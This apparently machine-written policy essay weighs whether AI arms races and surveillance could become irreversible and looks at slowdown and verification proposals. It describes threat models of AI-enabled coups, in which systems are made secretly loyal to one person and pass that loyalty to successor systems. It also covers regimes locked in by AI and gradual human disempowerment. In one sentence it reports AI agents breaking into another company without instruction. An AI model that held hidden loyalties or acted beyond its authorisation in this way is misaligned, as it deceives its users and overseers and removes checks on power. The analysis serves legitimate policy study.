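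No large nuclear power has disarmed completely, as the example of the 50 hidden warheads would lead us to expect. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and China's arsenal is growing. However, many governments also keep nuclear weapons because they believe the weapons prevent war. To the extent that governments keep them for this reason, nuclear arsenals persist by choice and are not locked in.

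### Surveillance that people ended

The Stasi had tens of thousands of employees with an interest in its survival, and it knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition. But its files were of little use once so few people were willing to act on them. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The government had assembled police, soldiers and party militia, but some militia members had refused to turn up, and local officials decided not to use force. Gorbachev had also made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the regime. Within four months, protesters had occupied the Stasi's headquarters in Berlin.

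The United States reformed its surveillance programs after they were exposed. In 1971 burglars broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania and gave newspapers documents that led to the discovery of the COINTELPRO campaign. Press reports of domestic spying by the Central Intelligence Agency then prompted a Senate investigation in 1975, chaired by Frank Church. The NSA stopped collecting telegrams under SHAMROCK that year. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence.

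In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. An official oversight board found no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. A federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress ended it in its existing form the next month. Reformers would probably have found it harder to end if it had been effective.

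### Section 702

Other surveillance powers adopted after the attacks of September 2001 have lasted much longer. Under Section 702 of FISA, intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The collection may also include messages from Americans who write to a target, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

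Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to codify key parts of a secret programme that President George W. Bush had created, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Congress gave the law an expiry date and set a new one at each renewal. The latest date, 12 June 2026, passed without a renewal. That week the House had rejected a temporary extension by 198 votes to 218. Democrats had refused to support any extension while Bill Pulte, a Trump loyalist with no known national security experience, was the president's choice for acting intelligence director. The dispute over his appointment blocked renewal, which years of argument about privacy had failed to do.

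Surveillance under Section 702 has continued since the law lapsed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), court authorisations issued before the lapse remain valid until they expire. The current ones run until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* After March, the government would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

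Congress had not settled the matter by early December. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Warner thought the renewal would have to be part of a larger bill. One candidate was the annual defence bill, but some lawmakers feared it would fail too (Jewish Insider, 2026, *So much to do, so little time*). More than two dozen advocacy groups opposed the plan and argued that AI has made reform more urgent because the government can now analyse Americans' data cheaply (Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*).

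Section 702 has lasted, but it isn't permanent, because its expiry dates force Congress to reconsider it. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and in 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures for such searches into law. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, so the programme may survive partly because it is useful. But outsiders depend on the FBI to police itself, and in 2025 the bureau closed an office that monitored for abuses, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

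### Would AI make reversal harder?

Governments gave up weapons when they could see their rivals doing the same, or when the rivalry had eased and they wanted to save money. Citizens ended surveillance programmes after someone exposed the programmes and people in authority refused to defend them. Fear and vested interests delayed these changes but did not prevent them.

AI could make weapons races and surveillance harder to reverse. A navy that scrapped its battleships needed years to replace them, but a government that deleted a military AI model could restore it from a hidden copy within hours. Governments would have less reason to cut surveillance if AI made it cheap. If AI systems did most of a spying agency's work, fewer people would know enough to expose its surveillance the way Edward Snowden did. Officials facing protests like those in Leipzig in 1989 could count on robot police to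 turn up, while human police might refuse.

AI could also strengthen oversight. Journalists could use it to search millions of leaked documents, and legislators could use it to check an agency's claims. But they would need access to the documents and systems, which the agency controls.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Two further mechanisms would be new, because they depend on AI doing work that governments have always needed people to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence over states without a coup or sudden AI takeover. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states depend on them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police carry out orders, and most people obey most laws without being forced.

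The process would begin with ordinary decisions to replace people with cheaper or better machines. Wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate, AI doubles the economy, and wages' share of it falls to 10 percent. A tax revolt by workers, which would once have cost the government 60 percent of its revenue, would now cost it only 10 percent, and the government would still collect 80 percent more than it did before AI. It would also need fewer human soldiers and officials, so it would have less to fear from a mutiny or a strike.

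Citizens might keep the vote but lose the bargaining power that makes governments respect it. Politicians could rely on AI systems to write laws that few people understand. Police could use AI to predict and prevent protests. If a government then decided to watch everyone, the public would have few ways to stop it.

International rivalry would speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that keep humans in charge of defence and economic planning to fall behind governments that don't. A president who prefers human generals might still replace them with AI because China had replaced its own.

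Oil states are the closest existing comparison. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with large oil revenues can pay for the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing the public, which makes them less dependent on their citizens. But the comparison is imperfect, and the evidence on oil is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over many decades and found in 2011 that relying on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it discovered oil and remained a democracy afterward, which suggests that the institutions a country has when advanced AI arrives could matter a great deal.

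### Coups and state-led projects

Gradual disempowerment might take decades, but a small group could use AI to seize power much faster. Coup plotters have always needed many people to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state personally. Someone at an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to that person, so that they appear to serve their users but would help that person seize power. If those systems helped to design their successors or a country's military AI, they could pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few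 people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most powerful ones among several institutions. These safeguards would also help against a government that wanted to make its surveillance permanent. But they require time and openness, and a country in a race has reason to move faster and share less.

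Katzke and Futerman fear that a state-led project to build superintelligence could end American democracy. A race would require the project to move quickly and in secret, so Congress, the courts and the public would have little say in what the system would obey. They think the system would need constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders.

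The Manhattan Project gives some support to both sides. It was so secret that Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb until he became president in April 1945. The next year, Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and American democracy survived. Yet the president can still order a nuclear launch without the approval of Congress or the courts, a concentration of power that has lasted eighty years. A superintelligence might also be very good at arresting political opponents, which nuclear weapons can't do.

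A private company with the only superintelligence could be just as dangerous as a government with one, and it would be less accountable to voters. The possibility of permanent dictatorship strengthens the case for keeping dictators from getting superintelligence first, but it is also a reason to decide who will control an American system before anyone builds it.

### AI that enforces its holders' rules

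Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, successors wanted something different, subjects rebelled or foreigners invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could allow a regime to avoid all of these. They think such a regime could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

To last, a regime would first have to record what its founders wanted. A constitution leaves room for interpretation, but an AI system that understood the founders' aims could be stored and consulted whenever a new question arose. The regime could keep copies in many places, compare them regularly, and replace any copy that had changed with one of the others.

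This kind of error correction can be extremely reliable. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the regime follows the majority and repairs the damaged copies annually. The chance that a majority fails in the same year is about one in 100,000 with five copies and about one in 80 million with nine. But these figures assume that the copies fail independently, and comparing the copies would not reveal a flaw they all shared from the start.

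The regime would also need AI systems to run its economy, police and army according to the stored aims. These systems would not age, and engineers could reset any that began to drift from those aims. A rival of similar strength could still threaten the regime, so Finnveden and colleagues' argument applies most clearly to a regime without serious competitors, such as a world government or a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

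### Reasons for doubt

Neither of these last two mechanisms has a historical precedent. No state has governed without human workers, soldiers and officials, and no ruler has had a machine that could understand and enforce his wishes after his death. The record of fallen dictatorships therefore can't show that AI-run ones would fall, but it also gives no direct evidence that they would last.

Predictions of permanent tyranny have a poor record. In 1979 the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick argued that the century's history gave no grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. Ten years later the communist governments of Eastern Europe were collapsing. People who expect AI to make tyranny permanent can answer that those governments needed soldiers who were willing to shoot, but Kirkpatrick also had good reasons for her view.

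Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment for assuming that people will slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his reading, it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that could slow it, such as protest and political conflict. People who expect to lose their jobs and influence might organise long before they do. His objection seems right about the early stages, when workers could still strike and soldiers could still refuse orders. It is less reassuring about the later stages, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that opposition would gradually lose its power. Jedlička also expects AI to provoke serious conflict, which could go badly.

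Permanent enforcement by AI is also technically difficult. The founders would have to specify what they wanted so well that their systems still pursued it in situations nobody had foreseen. Developers cannot yet do this reliably even for much simpler systems. If the founders failed, they might lose control of their systems. That loss could also be permanent, but it would not preserve their rules. The founders might also disagree, or leave their successors free to change course.

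A more limited form of lock-in could happen within a single country, using AI that is competent but imperfect. A nuclear-armed state that was safe from invasion could use such AI to watch its citizens and replace unreliable police officers. Its rulers might eventually lose power through a mistake, but several generations could live under them first.

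## Whether narrow AI and a slower pace would reduce the pressure

Avoiding lock-in is easier than escaping it, so critics of the race to superintelligence want to change how AI develops before anyone wins. Some want developers to build narrow systems instead of general ones. Others accept general systems but want them to arrive more slowly. A country could adopt either proposal without the other, and they would affect weapons and surveillance differently.

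### Pace and generality

The table shows what each combination would look like.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow AI** | Hospitals, factories and armies adopt specialised systems as quickly as companies can build them | Regulators approve each specialised system before anyone may use it, as they do with new drugs |
| **General AI** | Companies hurry to build AGI and then superintelligence | Companies keep building more capable general systems, but wait at each step for safeguards to catch up |

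The leading developers are mostly building general AI fast. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, urges them to go "full steam ahead" with controllable tools and put off AGI. Dario Amodei has recently proposed continuing to develop general AI, but more slowly. Medical regulators already approve scan-reading software case by case, but few people want every narrow system approved that way.

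A ban on superintelligence would fit any of these combinations except pursuing general AI quickly and as far as it can go. Companies could still build AGI under such a ban if they stopped it from improving itself much further.

### What counts as a tool

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) judges AI systems by three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without supervision), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He thinks the great danger is systems with a high degree of all three. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. A bot that bids in online auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier than those with one, and Aguirre would allow them with precautions. His "tool AI" therefore includes some general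 systems, such as a knowledgeable chatbot that only answers questions.

When Aguirre published this test in March 2025, he wanted to keep general AI at roughly human level. The best general systems now outperform most people at mathematics and programming, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company without anyone telling them to. Applying the test today might mean restricting coding agents that companies already sell, which would be much harder politically than forbidding products that don't exist yet.

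Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals. Control is part of the definition, so the difficult question is which systems qualify. He would leave that to national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. A company that wanted to sell an AGI would have to show that the chance of losing control of it was extremely low, just as the builder of a nuclear reactor must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and to coordinate them later.

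His argument depends on how likely loss of control is. He calls the competition a "suicide race" because he thinks both countries would lose if either finished it. A government that agreed would have nothing to gain by racing, but one that put the chance of disaster at 5 percent might still want to win, and would see a strict national standard as helping its rival.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, imagines a large collection of AI services that would each perform a task, such as translating text or designing a circuit. One of the tasks would be developing new services, and eventually the collection could do everything that an AGI could. In slides from a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) writes that being comprehensive "does the work" of being general.

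Drexler's proposal might make AI easier to control, since no single system would need broad goals. But it would do little to reassure rival governments. If a country had separate services for finding submarines, designing missile defences and breaking into command networks, its rivals would have as much to fear as if one program did all three. The services could also automate AI research, so an intelligence explosion would still be possible. Drexler acknowledges that the services could empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build.

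Choosing narrow AI therefore eases the rivalry only if it also limits what a country's systems can do together. Aguirre would limit the computing power that developers may use, for example by barring anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about a fiftieth of that, and AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a five-millionth. Such a cap could stop the largest general models and barely affect most narrow ones. It would restrict developers more today than when Aguirre proposed it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 had used about half of the limit by July 2025, and newer models may have passed it.

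### Proteins, drones and faces

Supporters of narrow AI usually assume that a narrow tool offers no decisive prize, so no country needs to panic about coming second. They also assume that countries can share the benefits, and that developers have less to keep secret, which would give spies less to look for.

AlphaFold fits these assumptions well. Google DeepMind published its code in 2021 and had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins by the following year. Biologists in China and the United States can use the same free database, and neither country has gained power over the other through it. But even a medical tool can become secret once it is valuable enough. In 2024, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with drug molecules, and initially withheld the code. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, designs drugs for profit.

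A related tool shows that narrow AI can also be dangerous. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reported changing a drug-design model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Making them would still have been difficult. Aguirre accepts that some narrow systems, such as an AI expert in virology, need strict rules.

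A drone with software that picks out tanks gives no decisive advantage, since an enemy can respond with decoys, jamming or drones of its own. But its benefits are hard to share with the people it is meant to attack. The software also has to stay secret, because an enemy who obtained it could test which paint patterns fool it. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. Developing tool AI at full speed could therefore include an arms race in drones.

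A government can use a face-recognition network against its own citizens, even though the network gives the country no military power over its rivals. The studies of Chinese police purchases suggest that police often buy the technology because of local unrest. Sharing it makes the problem worse in this case, because more police forces then have it.

Narrow AI is already used for weapons and surveillance, as drones and face-recognition networks show. Giving up superintelligence would remove a reason to build more of these systems, the fear of a rival's sudden breakthrough, but the existing ones would remain. So would today's language models, which could already read an entire country's messages cheaply. The AI Now Institute complains that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects their people. The same complaint would apply to a treaty that banned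 superintelligence but ignored police cameras.

Stopping short of AGI could also make lock-in less likely. Aguirre cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and others in which wages rise as AI takes over some of people's tasks, then collapse once it takes over too many. If AI development stopped before that point, people would keep much of the bargaining power they could otherwise lose through gradual disempowerment.

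### Do tools turn into agents?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not be content with AI that only gives advice. Gwern expects agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, to outcompete tools, which leave the actions to a person.

Agents are faster and cheaper because they don't wait for people. If human approval takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In tournaments where humans and chess programs played as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. By about 2007, the programs had improved so much that human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more of the games.

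Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, run experiments and look things up should learn more than one that only processes what engineers give it. An agent can also always choose to just answer questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

This second argument is less certain. Language models learned much of what they know by predicting text that people had already written, without acting on anything. But reinforcement learning has since made them much better at mathematics and programming, and the industry has moved quickly from chatbots to agents, as Gwern's economic argument predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that engineers can't keep an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because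 training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. A planning tool might even recommend that it be made into an agent, because, as *Tools want to become agents* points out, the AI is one of the most useful resources its owner has, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out.

These arguments mainly concern autonomy, which is different from generality. A self-driving car acts without waiting for a person, but that doesn't give it skills outside driving. Gwern's reasoning is most damaging to the idea of a highly capable general system that only answers questions, since a company could turn it into an agent with a little extra software. Aguirre admits that this kind of tool may be hard to keep passive. Systems that are narrow from the start are safer in this respect, but a targeting system that no longer needs approval becomes more dangerous even if it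 stays narrow.

Drexler is more optimistic about human control and argues that competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions. A warship under attack may have to fire without waiting for approval, but its government can usually take hours or days to decide whether to go to war, and would lose little by making that decision itself. This distinction is useful, but a leader who relies on AI for every forecast and list of options may have little left to decide.

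### China's AI Plus plan

China offers a partial test of whether a focus on applications makes rivals less afraid. In August 2025, its State Council published a detailed version of the AI Plus plan, which promotes AI in science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It doesn't set a date for building AGI or mention beating the United States to superintelligence.

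AI Plus fits some of the hopes for narrow AI. A Chinese factory that uses AI to find faulty parts does not threaten the American government, and Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models. But the agents the plan promotes run on general models, so it is not a commitment to narrow AI. Companies that sell millions of agents will also have more money and more reason to build better models. If China gets enough advanced chips, spreading AI quickly could be a step towards AGI.

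The plan also calls for using AI for public-security warnings and to maintain public order. China has meanwhile continued to develop autonomous weapons. A focus on applications evidently doesn't stop a government from using AI for surveillance or war.

China's AI Plus plan has also done little to reassure Washington, where officials still describe a race that America must win. They may doubt that the plan reveals China's real aims, or they may worry that Chinese companies will dominate world markets, a concern unrelated to superintelligence. AI Plus is therefore weak evidence against the view that narrow AI would calm the rivalry, because it was never a promise to give anything up. A verifiable promise to stop short of superintelligence might be more reassuring.

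### What a slower pace could change

Slowing down could reduce the winner's advantage. In an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead could equal five years of progress at today's pace. If governments halved today's pace, the same lead would equal three months of it. The formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* show that a smaller advantage also lowers the level of danger at which a country gains by pausing. And if new abilities came in small steps, a rival would have time to move its submarines or repair its software before the next step.

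But a slower pace doesn't change what superintelligence could do once someone builds it. If it would give its owner control over every other country, governments would still fear that outcome, even with more time to prepare.

A slower pace would also give institutions more time. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has two years to develop an international instrument. If AI sped up weapons research tenfold, the group would face twenty years' worth of new weapons before it finished. Courts and legislatures have the same problem, as the long disputes over Section 702 and Anthropic's contract show. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that society might adapt to lost jobs, faked media and AI surveillance, but only with much more time than it is likely to get. Institutions might not use the extra time, though. Congress had the chance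 to pass a bill to stop agencies buying personal data and did not, and a slower pace of AI development would not force it to.

A slower pace could also give safety research time to catch up. Suppose researchers need ten years to learn how to control a superintelligence, and developers are on course to build one in five. Halving the pace would give the researchers just enough time, but only if safety research doesn't slow down too. Safety researchers often need the newest models, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable systems. Many also work for the companies that would be slowing down. A good slowdown would therefore move money and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer. Under Tegmark's standards, companies would have a reason to do this, since they couldn't sell an AGI until they had shown they could control it.

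### What could go wrong with a slowdown

The most common objection to slowing down is that others would catch up. American developers would lose a six-month lead if they halved their pace for a year and Chinese developers did not. Keep the Future Human predicts that every country will use this argument about some other country. It says a race can end in only four ways: the competitors stop, one of them wins and stops the rest, they destroy each other's ability to continue, or they all reach superintelligence at about the same time. It argues that all but the first would be disastrous.

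A government could limit the danger by making its pause conditional. In Aguirre's example, the United States would ask companies to stop their largest training runs, urge other countries to do the same, and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. The United States would then risk losing a few months of its lead instead of all of it. That risk would be reasonable in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma the other side would use those months to catch up.

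Catching up could also make both countries more nervous. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take the greatest risks when they are close together, so a slowdown that brought rivals level could leave them in a long and tense contest. This is a serious problem if only the leader slows down. If everyone slowed down, the gap in months would stay about the same but matter less.

Computing power could also accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump afterwards. If the computing power a developer can afford grows fourfold each year, then without a pause, each year's model might use four times as much as the last. After a three-year pause, the next model could use 64 times as much as the last one before the pause, and nobody would have seen the steps in between. A pause might weaken demand for chips and make this jump smaller. But if narrow AI grew quickly in the meantime, companies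 would keep building data centres for it, and an agent built after the pause could immediately use all the tools they had developed. Governments could reduce the danger by raising a limit on computing power gradually instead of lifting it all at once.

Finally, a slowdown would delay benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points, even if we count only people alive today. Someone who thinks the risk is several percent and that the time would be well used could easily expect a reduction that large, but someone who thinks delay would achieve nothing would not.

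Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer but thinks narrow tools could provide most of the benefits. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Aguirre also points out that waiting is easier to reverse than rushing, since people can still build superintelligence later.

### The case for getting there sooner

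In a collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments know that something powerful is coming but not how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A slower pace would lengthen this period.

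She also expects AGI itself to prevent wars. Leaders could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, for instance to see how a rival might respond to a blockade. If both sides ran similar simulations, they might agree on which moves were likely to lead to war. Kreps doesn't think the United Nations could run such a system, so she proposes that governments and companies build their own systems and test them with common methods.

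Kreps's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that full AGI will take another 15 to 30 years, so hurrying could shorten a long period of uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years away, as many people now expect, there is much less to gain. The second is that governments can observe their rivals' progress through published test results, computing use and similar signs, but a race gives rivals reasons to hide these. Kreps recognises that a country that is open while its rival is secretive might fall behind.

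Kreps mainly wants clarity, which countries could have at a slower pace. Two governments that published their test results and limited their training runs would know more about each other than two governments racing in secret. Shared simulations might also help, but a leader who saw from them that a surprise attack would probably succeed could be encouraged to launch one.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, takes the opposite view in the same collection. He argues that competition makes companies cut corners, and that the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. He notes that companies used to hold back new models for months, whereas outside testers now often get a few days to a few weeks, though he accepts that better testing methods may explain part of this. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their safety policies that they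 might relax their safeguards if others did. Brundage's argument is more convincing for now, because his evidence comes from what companies have done, while the benefits Kreps describes depend on a system that nobody has built.

### If AI spreads slowly anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that a deliberate slowdown is needed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use them. The last step usually takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. That took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as gradually, especially in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. They would rather make society more resilient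 than restrict the technology.

If they are right, racing is as unnecessary as slowing down, because being first to invent something would bring little power by itself. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI competition as a sprint to build advanced AI followed by a marathon to use it well. Suppose the winner of the sprint gains 100 a year from AI but loses 50 to accidents, while a rival starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 25. The rival's total will overtake the winner's six years after the winner started. Jackson, a researcher at RAND, therefore sees the ability to prevent and recover from AI accidents as a competitive advantage. This gives governments a selfish reason to be careful, even if they don't trust each other.

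Both arguments apply better to the economy than to the race for military power. Hospitals adopt new technology slowly, but an AI company can use a better research agent on the day it works, and hackers can use new tools without changing any physical infrastructure. AI research and hacking are also the uses that could produce an intelligence explosion or a sudden attack. If superintelligence let whoever built it first disarm their rival, the slower competition to adopt AI would never take place. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a small lead in AI will decide which economy is richest, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger of a fast lead in cyberweapons or AI research.

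### What people have proposed

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and Aguirre helped found, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people eventually signed it, though the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists.

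The statement would leave narrow AI alone and would not limit the pace of any AI development short of superintelligence. Its breadth helped it attract people who agree on little else, but it also left open who would decide that scientists agreed, and how they could become confident that a superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published at about the same time, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. An organisation that wants a ban commissioned the poll, and answers to such questions can depend heavily on the wording.

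By the following summer, some of the debate had moved from whether to prohibit development to how fast it should go. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate how fast they develop AI, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which it could do alone.

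Amodei's plan would still develop general AI, but more slowly. This could ease the commercial pressure that makes companies cut corners. It would do less to ease the rivalry between states, because Amodei also wants to widen the American lead over China.

His competitors' responses were friendlier than one might expect. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI posted that "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Public agreement commits an executive to very little.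 Altman's promise to admit evaluators is more substantial, but evaluators can only report what they find, and neither he nor Musk agreed to a particular speed in these statements.

Companies would also find it hard to set a common pace without the government. American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so the companies might need official permission. Trump showed little interest in restraint. Within days of Amodei's essay, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

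On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". None of the accord's measures limits how fast a company may develop AI or how capable its systems may become. Beijing has warned about an intelligence explosion and agreed to talks, but it has not offered to slow its own companies either.

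Companies have therefore given the most support to the proposals that require the least of them. Outside evaluators could still be valuable if they let each company learn whether its rivals had slowed down.

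## Whether a slowdown can be checked without mass surveillance

Outside evaluators could show whether a few cooperative companies had slowed down, but governments would also want to know that no rival was hiding a project. An agreement between states would therefore need monitoring to verify it. If governments had to monitor every programmer and computer, a slowdown would lead to the surveillance that its supporters hope to avoid.

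### Watching buildings and watching people

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and learn almost nothing about anyone's private life. They would learn a great deal if they read what people type into chatbots, even if their only aim were to catch treaty violations. Whether a slowdown is compatible with privacy therefore depends largely on how much of the checking can be limited to the hardware in data centres.

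In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer a draft treaty that can serve as a test case. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, but admit that neither government is worried enough to agree to one yet.

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, which is a strict limit because DeepSeek's R1 model had already used about four times that many by January 2025. Developers could get exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars,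 which would allow much of the work on narrow AI to continue.

Inspectors can count computing operations, but the count is a crude measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a developer's case that its system is safe. But researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to judge such cases reliably.

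### What inspectors could check

Checking a slowdown could begin in the chip factories. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre. They would also need access to China's growing chip industry.

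Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. A site with 100,000 of them is difficult to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. To find the smaller sites, governments would have to check sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. Under the draft, countries would have 120 days to declare every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

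Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Power use, heat and network traffic give clues. Chips exchange much more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so inspectors could insist on cables too slow for training large models but fast enough to run finished ones for customers. They could also require operators to keep records of their training runs, and repeat some of the work to check them. Small groups of chips could escape these checks, but 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

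Employees who knew of a secret project could report it. The draft would cancel any contract that forbade them to speak and would offer them asylum. If a report seemed credible, inspectors could demand access to the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. However, the United States and China would both have to approve each of these inspections, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. A refusal would raise suspicion without revealing what was inside.

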